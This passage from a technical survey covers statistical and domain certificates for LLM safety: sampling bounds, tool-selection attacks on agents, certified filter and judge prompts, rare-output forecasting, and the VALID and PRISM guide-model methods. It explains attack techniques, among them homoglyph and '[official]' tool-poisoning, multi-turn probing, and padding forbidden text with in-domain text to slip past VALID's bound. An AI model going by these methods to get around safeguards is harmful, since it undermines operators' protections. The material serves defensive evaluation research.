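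The same method gives a lower limit, a failure probability that the system very likely exceeds. This limit is usually worthless for a model with safety training. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such models produce harmful outputs so rarely that ordinary sampling typically gives a lower limit of zero. The method it proposes steers the model towards harmful outputs as it generates text, which raises the lower limit while keeping it rigorous. This is possible in principle because the probability of any response found by a search can be calculated from the model's token probabilities, and the total probability of harmful responses can't be less than the sum for those already found. But a higher lower limit shows only that the system is at least that dangerous, so an operator who wants reassurance needs the upper limit.

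### Declaring a distribution of prompts or conversations

A tester who wants to certify a system needs a distribution that is realistic enough to matter and precise enough for others to sample from. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) say that earlier certification studies defined this distribution in one-off scripts, which policy makers and safety researchers who are not engineers could not check. They propose a small programming language, also called Lumos, in which the distribution is written as a short program.

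A Lumos program starts from a graph. Each node holds a piece of a scenario, such as a question or a road condition, and edges connect pieces that belong together. The program draws a random part of the graph and uses it to fill in a text template. It can also pass the text to a tool that makes an image. Each run produces an independent prompt from the same distribution, as the Clopper-Pearson calculation requires.

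Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on driving scenes. They found with high confidence that the model responds safely at most 10% of the time for right turns in rainy weather. They also tested whether Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, would reveal private email information when prompts tried to extract it, and found with 95% confidence that the probability of this was at least 24%. For the email test, they combined sampling with a verifier called Beaver, which gives a guarantee about all the model's possible responses to a given prompt, so they only had to sample prompts.

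Both results are convincing evidence against the models. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe statistical certification of a system seen only from outside as the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments. This is too strong as a general claim, because a developer who can read the model's token probabilities can sometimes prove a limit for every prompt, although an outsider who sees only the responses cannot.

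#### Whole conversations

A trial can be a complete conversation with a chatbot, as in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-Turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). Chaudhary and colleagues later rewrote one of the paper's tests in Lumos. That test uses a graph of questions meant to elicit harmful answers, with an edge between any two questions that are close in meaning. Each trial follows a random path through the graph that never visits the same question twice. The model receives the questions one at a time, each with the full conversation so far, and the trial counts as a failure if any answer is harmful. The share of failed trials gives a confidence limit on the probability that a random path of this kind produces a harmful answer.

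The edges keep the conversation coherent, so it resembles one user's questions around a subject rather than a list of unrelated requests. A real attacker would also read the answers and use them to choose the next question. A random path does not do this, so the resulting limit doesn't cover such an attacker.

Certifying single turns and multiplying the probabilities is simpler, but the certified limit soon becomes too low to be useful. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, ten turns are all safe with probability at least 0.90, and fifty with probability at least 0.61. The condition "whatever came before" is also hard to meet. In the test by Lei and colleagues, Llama-3.3's refusals depended heavily on what it had answered before, so a failure rate measured on opening messages may be a poor estimate of the rate at the tenth message. *Certified Multi-Turn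 Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve the per-turn approach. It sorts turns into a few modes, according to where they lie in the model's numerical representation of text, and counts the turns in each mode and the moves between modes. It then calculates the limit for the worst feasible sequence, which is better than simple multiplication when some modes are safer than others. In experiments on six models, the measured safety was above the certified limit each time. This is expected of a valid limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is tight.

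A tester who treats each whole conversation as one trial doesn't have to assume anything about how one turn affects the next. But each conversation then adds only one pass or failure to the count, no matter how long it is.

### A certificate of fragility: LLMCert-T

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of a statistical certificate with an attack success rate, but for a different kind of system. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling external tools such as a calendar or an email program. An agent often finds its tools in a public registry where anyone can publish. A program called the retriever searches the registry and shortlists the ten best matches. The language model then reads their names and descriptions and picks one tool. An attacker can mislead the agent by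 publishing a tool with an attractive description.

Yeon and colleagues propose a framework called LLMCert-T. In its main configuration, the registry holds 300 ordinary tools, and each trial starts with a random user request. A second language model, the generator, writes five misleading tools and adds them to the registry. It may copy the input format of a real tool, replace letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, or append labels such as "v2" and "[official]". After the agent chooses a tool, the generator sees the choice and writes five new tools meant to be more persuasive. This continues for up to ten rounds. The trial counts as correct only if the agent chose a suitable tool in every round.

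This attacker adapts, but the trials are still independent draws from one distribution because the generator starts over each time with the same rules. A declared distribution can therefore include an attacker who learns during the attack, but not one who changes his rules after reading the certificate.

Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of five kinds of misleading tool, in five batches of 200 with different random seeds, and calculated the upper 95% limit on the probability of a correct trial. With Llama-3.1 (8B) as the agent, the limits after ten rounds were as follows.

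| Test | What the added tools do | Upper limit on correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor selection | Look more authoritative than the right tool but do not do the job | 0.20 |
| Top-N saturation | Crowd the right tool off the shortlist with near-copies | 0.20 |
| Privilege escalation | Ask for administrator rights the user does not have | 0.65 |
| Abstention trigger | Contain warnings that make the agent refuse | 0.73 |
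| Intent shifting | Do a similar but different job | 0.75 |

Without any added tools, the agent chose correctly about 77% of the time. In one distractor trial, a user wanted to book a meeting room, and in nine rounds out of ten the agent chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", a tool that was only a description and could not book anything.

#### The comparison with an attack success rate

For the distractor test, Yeon and colleagues also measured an ordinary attack success rate of 52% over 100 trials, with one fixed set of added tools for each request. The agent therefore chose correctly in 48% of trials. The certified upper limit on correct behaviour was 50% with one round and 20% with ten. The researchers write that the two measures agree at one round but diverge with more rounds, and that the ten-round figure is closer to the risk in deployment.

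At one round, the failure rate of 0.52 corresponds to a success rate of 0.48. This is the figure to compare with 0.50, which is an upper limit on the success rate. An observed success rate a little under 0.48 in 1,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.50, so the two tests found about the same success rate.

The divergence at ten rounds comes mainly from the change of attacker and rule, and very little of it comes from certification. A ten-round trial is correct only if all ten choices are, so the attacker gets ten attempts and needs one success, as with an any-of-K rate. Across the five batches, the agent got 13% to 21% of the ten-round trials right, with an average of 18%. An attack success rate measured with the same adaptive attacker and rule would therefore have been about 0.82. The change of attacker and rule accounts for the drop from 0.48 to 0.18, and the confidence limit accounts for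 the difference between 0.18 and 0.20.

If each choice independently had a 48% chance of being right, the agent would get through ten rounds less than once in a thousand trials, far below the observed 18%. The agent must therefore have handled some requests correctly almost regardless of what the generator added, while others were easy to disrupt.

#### Why the limit is no evidence of safety

An upper limit of 0.20 on correct behaviour certifies that the agent is fragile, since it means the agent very likely does the right thing in no more than a fifth of such trials. Yeon and colleagues chose an upper limit because a low one rules out the high reliability that a test with ordinary tools would suggest.

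An upper limit on correct behaviour is misleading as a safety score, because it rises when the tester runs fewer trials. Two correct trials out of ten give a limit of 0.51, which looks much better than 0.20 even though the observed rate is about the same. The limit of 0.75 for intent shifting does not guarantee any correct behaviour. To show that an agent is reliable, an operator needs a lower limit on correct behaviour, or equivalently an upper limit on failure.

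Evidence of fragility still holds against a stronger attacker. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator, for example one with access to the agent's internals, might produce an even smaller limit, but that would only reinforce the conclusion. If an average attacker from the distribution succeeds 80% of the time, the best attacker succeeds at least as often. By contrast, a better attacker could make a certificate of safety from the same trials irrelevant.

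How much depends on the attacker is clear from their other experiments. When the generator did not see the agent's choices, the ten-round distractor limit was 0.37 instead of 0.20. With one added tool per round it was 0.39, and with ten it was 0.09. A retriever that removed near-duplicate tools raised the saturation limit from 0.20 to 0.45, but when the generator took this defence into account, the limit fell to 0.24. All of these are correct certificates for nearly the same agent. (Errors by the judge mattered less. People agreed with it on 186 of 200 outcomes, and correcting for its false passes moved the two lowest limits by at most 0.05.)

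### Certified filters

An operator with a filter in front of the model may want to certify the filter. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, consider a general-purpose language model used as a filter, with a system prompt instructing it to answer each input with BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models do not return confidence scores, so the operator has no threshold to adjust but can change the wording of the system prompt.

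The missed-attack rate is the share of malicious inputs that the filter allows. The operator chooses the maximum acceptable rate, $\alpha$. The aim is to find the wording that lets through the most harmless inputs while keeping the missed-attack rate below $\alpha$ with a stated confidence, which was 90% in the experiments.

In the simpler of the two procedures, called CPS, an automatic optimiser writes 20 candidate prompts from training data. The operator tests all 20 on fresh data and calculates a Clopper-Pearson limit for each. Because the best of 20 mediocre prompts may look good by luck, each limit must hold with more than 90% confidence. CPS divides the permitted error of 10% by 20, so each limit has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. It keeps the prompts whose limit is below $\alpha$ and chooses the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing.

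Certification is demanding when the sample is small. Deepset, one of the four datasets, had only 149 malicious messages left for certification. Under the Clopper-Pearson formula, CPS can certify a prompt at 10% on this sample only if the prompt misses at most five messages, or 3.4%. CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of twelve prompt-injection settings.

The second procedure, CRISP, succeeded in all twelve. It repeatedly rewrites the prompts in response to the certification results. Ordinarily this would invalidate the limit, because the prompts would come to fit the particular examples used for certification. CRISP avoids this by giving the search only coarse answers about the certification data and stopping it when its query budget runs out.

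On held-out test data, the missed-attack rate was at or below the target in every setting where a procedure had certified a prompt. On BIPIA, a collection of texts, some with hidden instructions, CRISP with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini missed 2% of attacks at a target of 10% but blocked 42% of harmless texts. At a target of 30%, it missed 20% and blocked 14%. Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 new splits of the BIPIA data with a target of 20%. It certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the target, with an average missed-attack rate of 9%. This is better than the promised 90%, which suggests that the method is more cautious than it needs to be, at some loss of usefulness. These runs test the guarantee only on data from one source, where its conditions hold by construction.

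Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate applies to independent draws from the distribution that supplied the certification data, and that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the model behind the filter can invalidate it. They also say it does not cover adaptive attackers, or even attackers who try again.

The CRISP paper also reports a test of repeated attempts, but as a diagnostic and not as part of the guarantee. For each of 30 malicious texts, the attacker could send up to 100 altered versions and needed only one to get through. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers eventually let through 80% of the texts, while the CRISP prompt with a 10% target let through at most 7%. The difference is large, but 7% of 30 is only two texts, and two failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

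The certificate also covers only the filter. The model may still refuse an attack that the filter misses, so the missed-attack rate can be well above the share of attacks that produce harmful output. If every attack has to pass the filter first, an upper bound on the missed-attack rate is also an upper bound on the attack success rate, for the same distribution of attacks and a single attempt.

### Certified judges

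*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies a model that reads a prompt and a response and decides whether the response is safe. Such judges filter outputs, and testers use them to count successful attacks. The certificate is an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the judge's average error over the prompts and responses of one chatbot.

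The usual way to get such a limit is to hold out some labelled examples from training. Because labelled safety data can be scarce, Lamb and colleagues want to use the same examples for training and certification. A judge may do well on its training examples only because it has memorised them, so the limit has to include a penalty. PAC-Bayes theory, from the mathematics of machine learning, provides a penalty that depends on how many bits it takes to write down what the judge learned.

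The reason is the same as for the 20 candidate prompts. With $b$ bits one can describe at most $2^b$ adjustments to a judge, and training in effect picks a good one. The more adjustments there were to choose from, the more of the chosen one's success may be luck. Lamb and colleagues therefore start from an existing safety judge and let training make only a tiny adjustment. In one configuration of Llama Guard 3 (8B), a judge from Meta, they cut the description of the adjustment from 576 bits to 80 by storing one scaling factor for the whole model instead of one per layer.

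Even 80 bits raise the limit considerably when data are scarce. The smallest dataset had 792 examples, and by the formula, if a judge made no mistakes on them, the limit on its error rate would be about 8%. If the operator had not used these examples in training, the Clopper-Pearson limit would have been 0.4%, but the operator would have needed other examples to train on.

On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the upper limits on the compressed judges' error rates were between 0.169 and 0.226. Judges trained with a standard fine-tuning method needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and their limit was 1, which holds for any judge because an error rate cannot exceed 1. On test data, the compressed judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the standard judges.

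These limits are an achievement for the theory, but they still allow a high error rate, up to 17% or 23%. They also count both kinds of mistake together. If 5% of a chatbot's responses are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of only 5%. A certificate on total error can therefore look excellent even if the judge catches no unsafe responses. The limit on missed attacks that Jawad and colleagues use is more relevant to safety.

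Lamb and colleagues point out that the distribution may contain adversarial prompts, and one of their datasets, Egida, consists of jailbreak attempts. The distribution itself has to stay the same, along with the chatbot, its system prompt and its sampling settings. After any change, the operator has to compute the certificate again on labelled examples from the new distribution. This is manageable when the operator makes the change, but an attacker who develops a new method also changes the distribution without telling the operator.

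### Outputs too rare to sample

Running three billion trials to certify a restaurant's ordering bot is impractical, so some researchers try to estimate the probability of outputs that never occurred in the test. Their methods need far fewer trials, but they use assumptions in place of the missing data and produce estimates, not certificates.

#### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that the model's response to each test prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They do this because a refusal does not show how close the model came to answering. For example, two prompts might both lead to refusals, even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10 million. A pass-or-fail test gives them the same result, although the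 first is much more worrying.

If users send $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and get one response to each, the probability of at least one bad response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. In practice, a few prompts with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk. The forecast concerns these prompts, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones than a small test did.

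Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. They assume that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

so the extreme scores lie on a straight line when plotted this way. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the riskiest prompt in a deployment of $n$ prompts, they look for the score at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$. A test with 1,000 prompts can in this way produce a forecast for 100,000. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which predicts such a line when the tail of the scores behaves like a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extremes tend towards under fairly general conditions.

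The forecasting method was tested on two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and their base versions, using prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

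The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. An operator who relied on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of these.

The forecasts also assume, as Jones and colleagues state, that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and, in the misuse experiments, that attackers do not adapt. With only ten scores, another test set might give quite a different line. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword because they could read it directly from the model's token probabilities, but the model could give the same information in many other words. The method is most useful as an early warning, because a developer can learn of a problem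 from a steep line before any user has seen it. A reassuring line is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

#### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed a stricter version of the problem, which is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. They asked how often small language models that always choose the most probable next token would output one particular token.

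"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model outputs a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the biased search by weighting each input to reflect its probability under the original distribution. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and uses it to estimate how often the model would output the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

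*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines where these methods fail for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that works and returns an estimate of exactly zero, which an operator might mistake for perfect safety. The leading extrapolation method splits the model's internal numbers into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, so that $n$ real inputs yield $n^2$ artificial ones. The components are not independent, and the method tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. Parulekar and Liu also object to a correction that Wu and Hilton applied before scoring the estimates, because fitting it requires knowing the true probabilities.

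Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. The method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, varies them slightly and repeats this until some of them produce it. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than the extrapolation method in models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it in models with two. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable in a safety audit.

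This work covers only single tokens in models with a few layers. A commercial model is much larger, and a plan for tax fraud can take countless forms. The new method also gives no guarantee, because it varies the internal states according to a fitted model of what is typical, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on how good that fit is.

### The average that remains

A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's logs and sees three failures can report an attack success rate of 0.3%. Applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to the same result gives a statistical certificate that the failure rate is at most 0.77%, with 95% confidence. The certificate accounts for sampling error and requires the tester to state where the prompts came from. Both numbers describe the same quantity, the average failure rate over a distribution of prompts.

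The certificate, like an attack success rate, can therefore fail to reveal a prompt that works every time. If such a prompt makes up one in 100,000 logged messages, 1,000 random draws will miss it 99% of the time, and the certificate will be correct whether or not the draws include it.

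## Domain certificates: a limit that holds for every prompt

A domain certificate limits the probability of a forbidden response to any prompt, including prompts too rare for random sampling to find. Emde and colleagues introduced these certificates and a method for obtaining them, VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal).

### Atomic and domain certificates

Take a single response $y$, for example one particular tax-fraud plan, word for word. A system has an atomic certificate for $y$ at level $\varepsilon_y$ if

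$$L(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The prompt can be any length and end in any string of junk characters. The certificate covers only this exact response, so moving one comma in the plan makes it a different response with its own limit.

Operators want the limit on the tax-fraud plan to be tiny. The limit on a sensible answer about fever can be close to 1, which lets the system give that answer.

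The domain certificate is the highest of these limits over the forbidden set $F$. A system is certified at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$L(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \in F$$

This still limits each forbidden response separately, and the chance of getting any one of them can be much larger.

Nobody can list every forbidden response, so Emde and colleagues calculate the certificate for a finite test set of off-topic responses and treat the result as an approximation for all of $F$. The limit is proven for every prompt, but that it extends to untested forbidden responses is only inferred from the sample.

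### How VALID works

VALID combines two models. The main model $L$, a large general-purpose model, writes the responses. The guide model $G$, a small model trained only on in-domain text, calculates the probability of each response without using the prompt. A guide trained on health advice would give a paragraph about fever a fairly high probability for its length, and a tax-fraud plan an extremely low one.

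For each prompt $x$, the system goes through these steps:

1. The main model generates a complete response $y$ with $N$ tokens.
2. The system calculates $L(y \mid x)$, the probability of this response under the main model, and $G(y)$, its probability under the guide.
3. The response passes, and the user receives it, if
$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$
where $k$ is a threshold that the operator has chosen.
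4. If the response fails, the system discards it and the main model generates another. After $T$ failures the system gives up and returns "Abstained".

The left side of the test measures, in bits, how much more probable the response is as a reply from the main model than as in-domain text. The threshold $k$ is the largest average gap allowed per token. With $k = 5$, the main model may assign each token, on average, up to $2^5 = 32$ times the probability that the guide assigns it.

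The threshold has to grow with the length of the response because the gap does. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the response is in-domain and 0.01 if it is off-topic. The gap is 1 bit per token for the in-domain response and about 3.3 bits per token for the off-topic one, so a threshold of 2 bits per token separates them at any length. A fixed threshold of 10 bits for the whole response would accept a three-token off-topic response and reject an eleven-token in-domain one.

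### Why the limit holds

The proof takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Whether $y$ passes the test for this prompt is not random, since both probabilities are fixed numbers. If it fails, the system never returns it in reply to $x$, so its probability is zero and any limit holds. If it passes, we can rearrange the test to get

$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \, G(y)$$

The main model generates $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$ on each attempt, and there are at most $T$ attempts. The probability that $y$ comes up on at least one of them is no greater than the sum over the attempts. If $M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the complete system returns $y$, then

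$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

An attacker can raise or lower $L(y \mid x)$ by changing the prompt, but the test compares it with $G(y)$, which the attacker cannot change because the guide never receives the prompt.

The proof also assumes nothing about how well the main model behaves. The limit would hold even if the model had no safety training, as long as $L(y \mid x)$ is the true probability that the system generates $y$. An operator could break this condition by accident, for example by running the chatbot at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, but calculating $L(y \mid x)$ for the test at temperature 1. A response that passes the test could then appear every time, even if its calculated limit was one in a billion. The operator also needs the main model's token probabilities, which not every hosted model provides.

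The guide determines how low the limit is. Emde and colleagues start from an ideal guide that gives every forbidden response a probability of zero, so the limit for each of these responses would also be zero. A real guide gives them small positive probabilities, and the factor $2^{kN}$ can cancel much of the benefit.

### A worked example

Let $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, and suppose for simplicity that the guide gives every token in a response the same probability.

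| Response | Tokens | Guide's probability per token | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and off-topic | 50 | $2^{-7}$ | $2^{250} \cdot 2^{-350} = 2^{-100}$ |
| Long and in-domain | 50 | $2^{-4}$ | $2^{250} \cdot 2^{-200} = 2^{50}$ |
| Short and off-topic | 5 | $2^{-7}$ | $2^{25} \cdot 2^{-35} = 2^{-10}$ |

The long off-topic response has a limit of about $10^{-30}$, so in practice no user will see that exact text. The limit for the in-domain response is above 1, so it restricts nothing, as the operator wants. The in-domain response passes the test whatever the prompt.

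The limit is weak for the short off-topic response. It is about one in a thousand, even though the guide assigns each of the response's tokens as low a probability as those of the long one. An attacker who found the best possible prompt might get the short response after roughly a thousand tries.

Each token multiplies the limit by $2^k$ times the guide's probability for that token. With $k = 5$, a token lowers the limit if the guide's probability for it is below 1/32, and raises it if the probability is higher. A long off-topic response has many tokens that lower the limit, and a short one has few. The operator can lower all the limits by choosing a smaller $k$, but then more in-domain responses fail the test.

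### What the best attacker can still do

Attackers normally try to make the response they want as probable as possible, but with VALID this can cause the response to be rejected. The 50-token off-topic response in the example passes only if its probability under the main model is at most $2^{-100}$. If a prompt raises the probability of each token to 1/2, the whole response has probability $2^{-50}$, which is far above that limit, so the system discards it.

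Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the response "The cow drinks milk". The response is very probable after an instruction to repeat it, less probable after the question of what a cow drinks, and least probable after the question of which animal drinks milk. If it fails the test after the question about cows, it will also fail after the instruction to repeat it, but it may pass after the question about animals. The attacker's best prompt therefore raises the probability up to the threshold and no further. If such a prompt exists, the attacker can reach the certified limit but not exceed it.

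They expect this to be harder than attacking an ordinary model. The attacker probably has no access to the guide and learns only whether a response passed. This is plausible, but they did not run any attacks. The prompts in their experiments come from ordinary datasets, and their appendix on attacks is theoretical. The limit holds without such a test because the proof covers every prompt, but a test could show whether attackers can get what they want in a form with a high limit.

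An attacker rarely insists on one exact response. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that asks the model to repeat a junk string and then explain how to build a bomb. If the guide happens to assign the string a high probability, the whole response is more likely to pass. They think the attack is very unlikely to produce coherent and harmful text, because the guide's training data contains nothing about building bombs.

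The formula is less reassuring because an attacker can pad a response with ordinary in-domain text. In the worked example, each in-domain token doubles the limit and each off-topic token divides it by four. Suppose the attacker asks for 100 tokens of health advice followed by a 50-token tax-fraud plan. The limit for the combined response is $2^{100} \cdot 2^{-100} = 1$, so the response passes whatever the prompt. The theorem still holds, because 1 is a valid limit, but a domain certificate calculated on wholly off-topic responses would not show the operator this problem. A threshold of $k = 4$ would solve it in this example, where every in-domain token has the same probability. Real in-domain answers vary, and a lower threshold rejects more of them.

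### The origin in copyright research

VALID adapts an idea from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who wanted to guarantee that a model would not reproduce copyrighted works from its training data. For each work $C$, they compare the model $p$ with a "safe" model trained without access to $C$. They call $p$ $k$-near access-free if, in the strictest version of their definition,

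$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

for every work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$. The safe model could normally reproduce $C$ only by coincidence, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the length of the work. The probability under $p$ can be at most $2^k$ times as large. To build such a model, they split the training data in two so that different copyrighted works end up in different halves, train a model on each half and combine the two with the original model.

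The inequality has the same form as the one in VALID, except that the safe model receives the prompt. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that includes a full copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model will print it too, so the guarantee holds even though the output is a copy. They consider this reasonable, because nobody would blame a word processor for text that its user pasted in. In a domain certificate it would be a serious flaw, because a user could raise the limit on a forbidden response by putting the right words in the prompt. Emde and colleagues avoid this by not giving the guide the prompt.

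*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy works verbatim. The guarantee protects against one prompt written independently of the training data, but not against many prompts, or even one prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright does not cover. VALID's limit holds for prompts of any origin, including those based on a work's ideas, but it is also vulnerable to many prompts. Every new request is another chance to get the forbidden response. A user can also ask for a long forbidden text a few words at a time, and the limit is weak for such short responses.

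### The medical experiment

Emde and colleagues tested VALID most thoroughly on medical questions. The main model was Meta's Llama 3 (8B), and the guide was about a fortieth of its size, with 184 million parameters. They trained the guide from scratch on roughly 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset based on biomedical research papers, then trained it further on Llama's own answers to PubMedQA questions. Both rounds of training together took about two hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

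For the forbidden set, they used answers from SQuAD, a general-knowledge dataset, after removing its medical categories. They also removed ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which could be about a disease. They focused on answers of at least 10 tokens because, they argue, modern language models tend to give long answers. But a user can ask for a short answer, which VALID limits least.

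They first chose $k$ so that VALID rejected 10% of the medical answers. At this setting, 95% of the off-topic answers had an atomic limit below $10^{-10}$. The same was true in two other experiments, with Shakespeare's plays and news about computer science as the target domains.

A domain certificate is harder to get because the worst answer in the test set determines it. An operator would choose the level $\varepsilon$ first, then lower $k$ until the bound for even the worst answer was below $\varepsilon$. To get a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ on this test set with one attempt per prompt, VALID had to reject 15% of the medical answers.

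The same method did much better as a plain filter without a certificate. At the threshold that best separated the two groups, it rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and only 1% of the medical ones. Using the domain certificate therefore means rejecting about 14 more of every 100 medical answers.

#### Off-topic answers that passed without an attack

The answers in these tests came from the datasets. In a real deployment the main model writes them, so Emde and colleagues also had Llama generate answers to both kinds of question. They compared the certified limit for each off-topic answer with the probability that unprotected Llama would give that answer to the ordinary question. When VALID rejected 10% of medical answers, the limit for the median off-topic answer was $10^{33}$ times lower than this probability.

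For at least a tenth of the off-topic answers, however, the limit was $10^{8}$ or more times the answer's probability under the main model. With one attempt, VALID passes a response exactly when its probability under that model is no higher than the limit, so all of these answers would have reached the user without any attack. They would not have violated any atomic certificate, because each exact wording was improbable enough to be within its limit.

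#### Retries and the size of the guide

Allowing more attempts helps legitimate users more than it weakens the limit. With five attempts instead of one, the false rejection rate fell by about half at most thresholds, while the limit became five times higher, a small change when the limit is $10^{-10}$. Extra attempts help only if the main model's answers vary. At a temperature close to zero, it would generate the same rejected answer five times.

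Emde and colleagues also tried guides with 27 million and 60 million parameters. The smallest guide was clearly worse than the others. The largest gave the best domain certificates, although the middle one was about as good on the median atomic limit.

VALID uses a general model to write the answers and a small guide model, trained only on in-domain text, just to tell in-domain text from other text. Deploying the guide alone would be safer than deploying the general model alone, but the general model writes better answers. In a toy number-sorting task, the general model produced valid sequences 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for a model trained only on in-domain text.

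#### How many correct answers survive

Emde and colleagues adapted the PubMedQA benchmark to measure the loss of useful answers. The main model has to choose the correct option from "yes", "no" and "maybe", and VALID has to accept the dataset's written answer to the same question. Llama scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% with one of $10^{-10}$.

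These scores may not match what users would experience, because a user would receive Llama's own text and not the dataset's written answer. The questions also resemble the ones on which the guide was trained. On medical and biological questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the score was 37.1% with a domain certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with one of $10^{-10}$. At a looser threshold without a useful domain certificate, it was 65%. (Emde and colleagues had published incorrect MMLU results in an earlier version of the paper and corrected them.)

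They say this happens because the exam answers look different from the research answers in the guide's training data, so the guide assigns many of them a low probability. They believe training the guide on similar questions would help a lot. An operator would therefore need training data that resembles what the chatbot's users ask, which may be hard to collect before launch.

### Context, meaning and cost

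Because the guide does not receive the prompt, it may accept "Once a year" from a tax chatbot even when the question was about showering. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question. The guide would then evaluate a sentence about showering once a year, which is improbable in text about tax. This should help with ordinary questions, but an attacker can ask for a three-word reply, which leaves little room to repeat the subject.

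Giving the guide the prompt would solve the problem of context, but it would invalidate the proof because the attacker could then influence both sides of the test. A certificate that accounts for the question would need another way to keep the attacker's words from raising the limit.

A small guide model may also assign about the same probability to "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID can probably keep a model from answering on other subjects but cannot make its answers within the domain correct or safe.

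VALID also uses more computing power. Every response has to go through the guide, and the main model may have to write up to $T$ responses. If each attempt fails with probability $\phi$, the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1 - \phi^T}{1 - \phi}$$

With $T = 5$, a legitimate question whose answers fail 10% of the time takes about 1.1 attempts on average, while an off-topic request whose answers always fail takes all five. Someone who wants free computer code from a restaurant's chatbot would get nothing, but the restaurant would pay for five discarded answers. The test also requires the complete response, so the chatbot can't show its answer word by word as it writes.

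### PRISM: a guide that already knows the language

A guide trained from scratch on a narrow dataset may be too weak to recognise the domain reliably. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose PRISM (PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification), which builds the guide from an existing language model instead.

A pretrained model makes a poor guide without further training because its training data covers nearly every topic, so it does not assign a low probability to off-topic text. Llama 3.2 (1B), used this way, caught only 20% of the off-topic answers. It was therefore trained on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones. The off-topic answers came from SQuAD, from people's conversations with ChatGPT and from a dataset generated by another Llama model. VALID does not need off-topic examples to train its guide,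 but they are easy to collect.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to train the guide. Two of them worked well:

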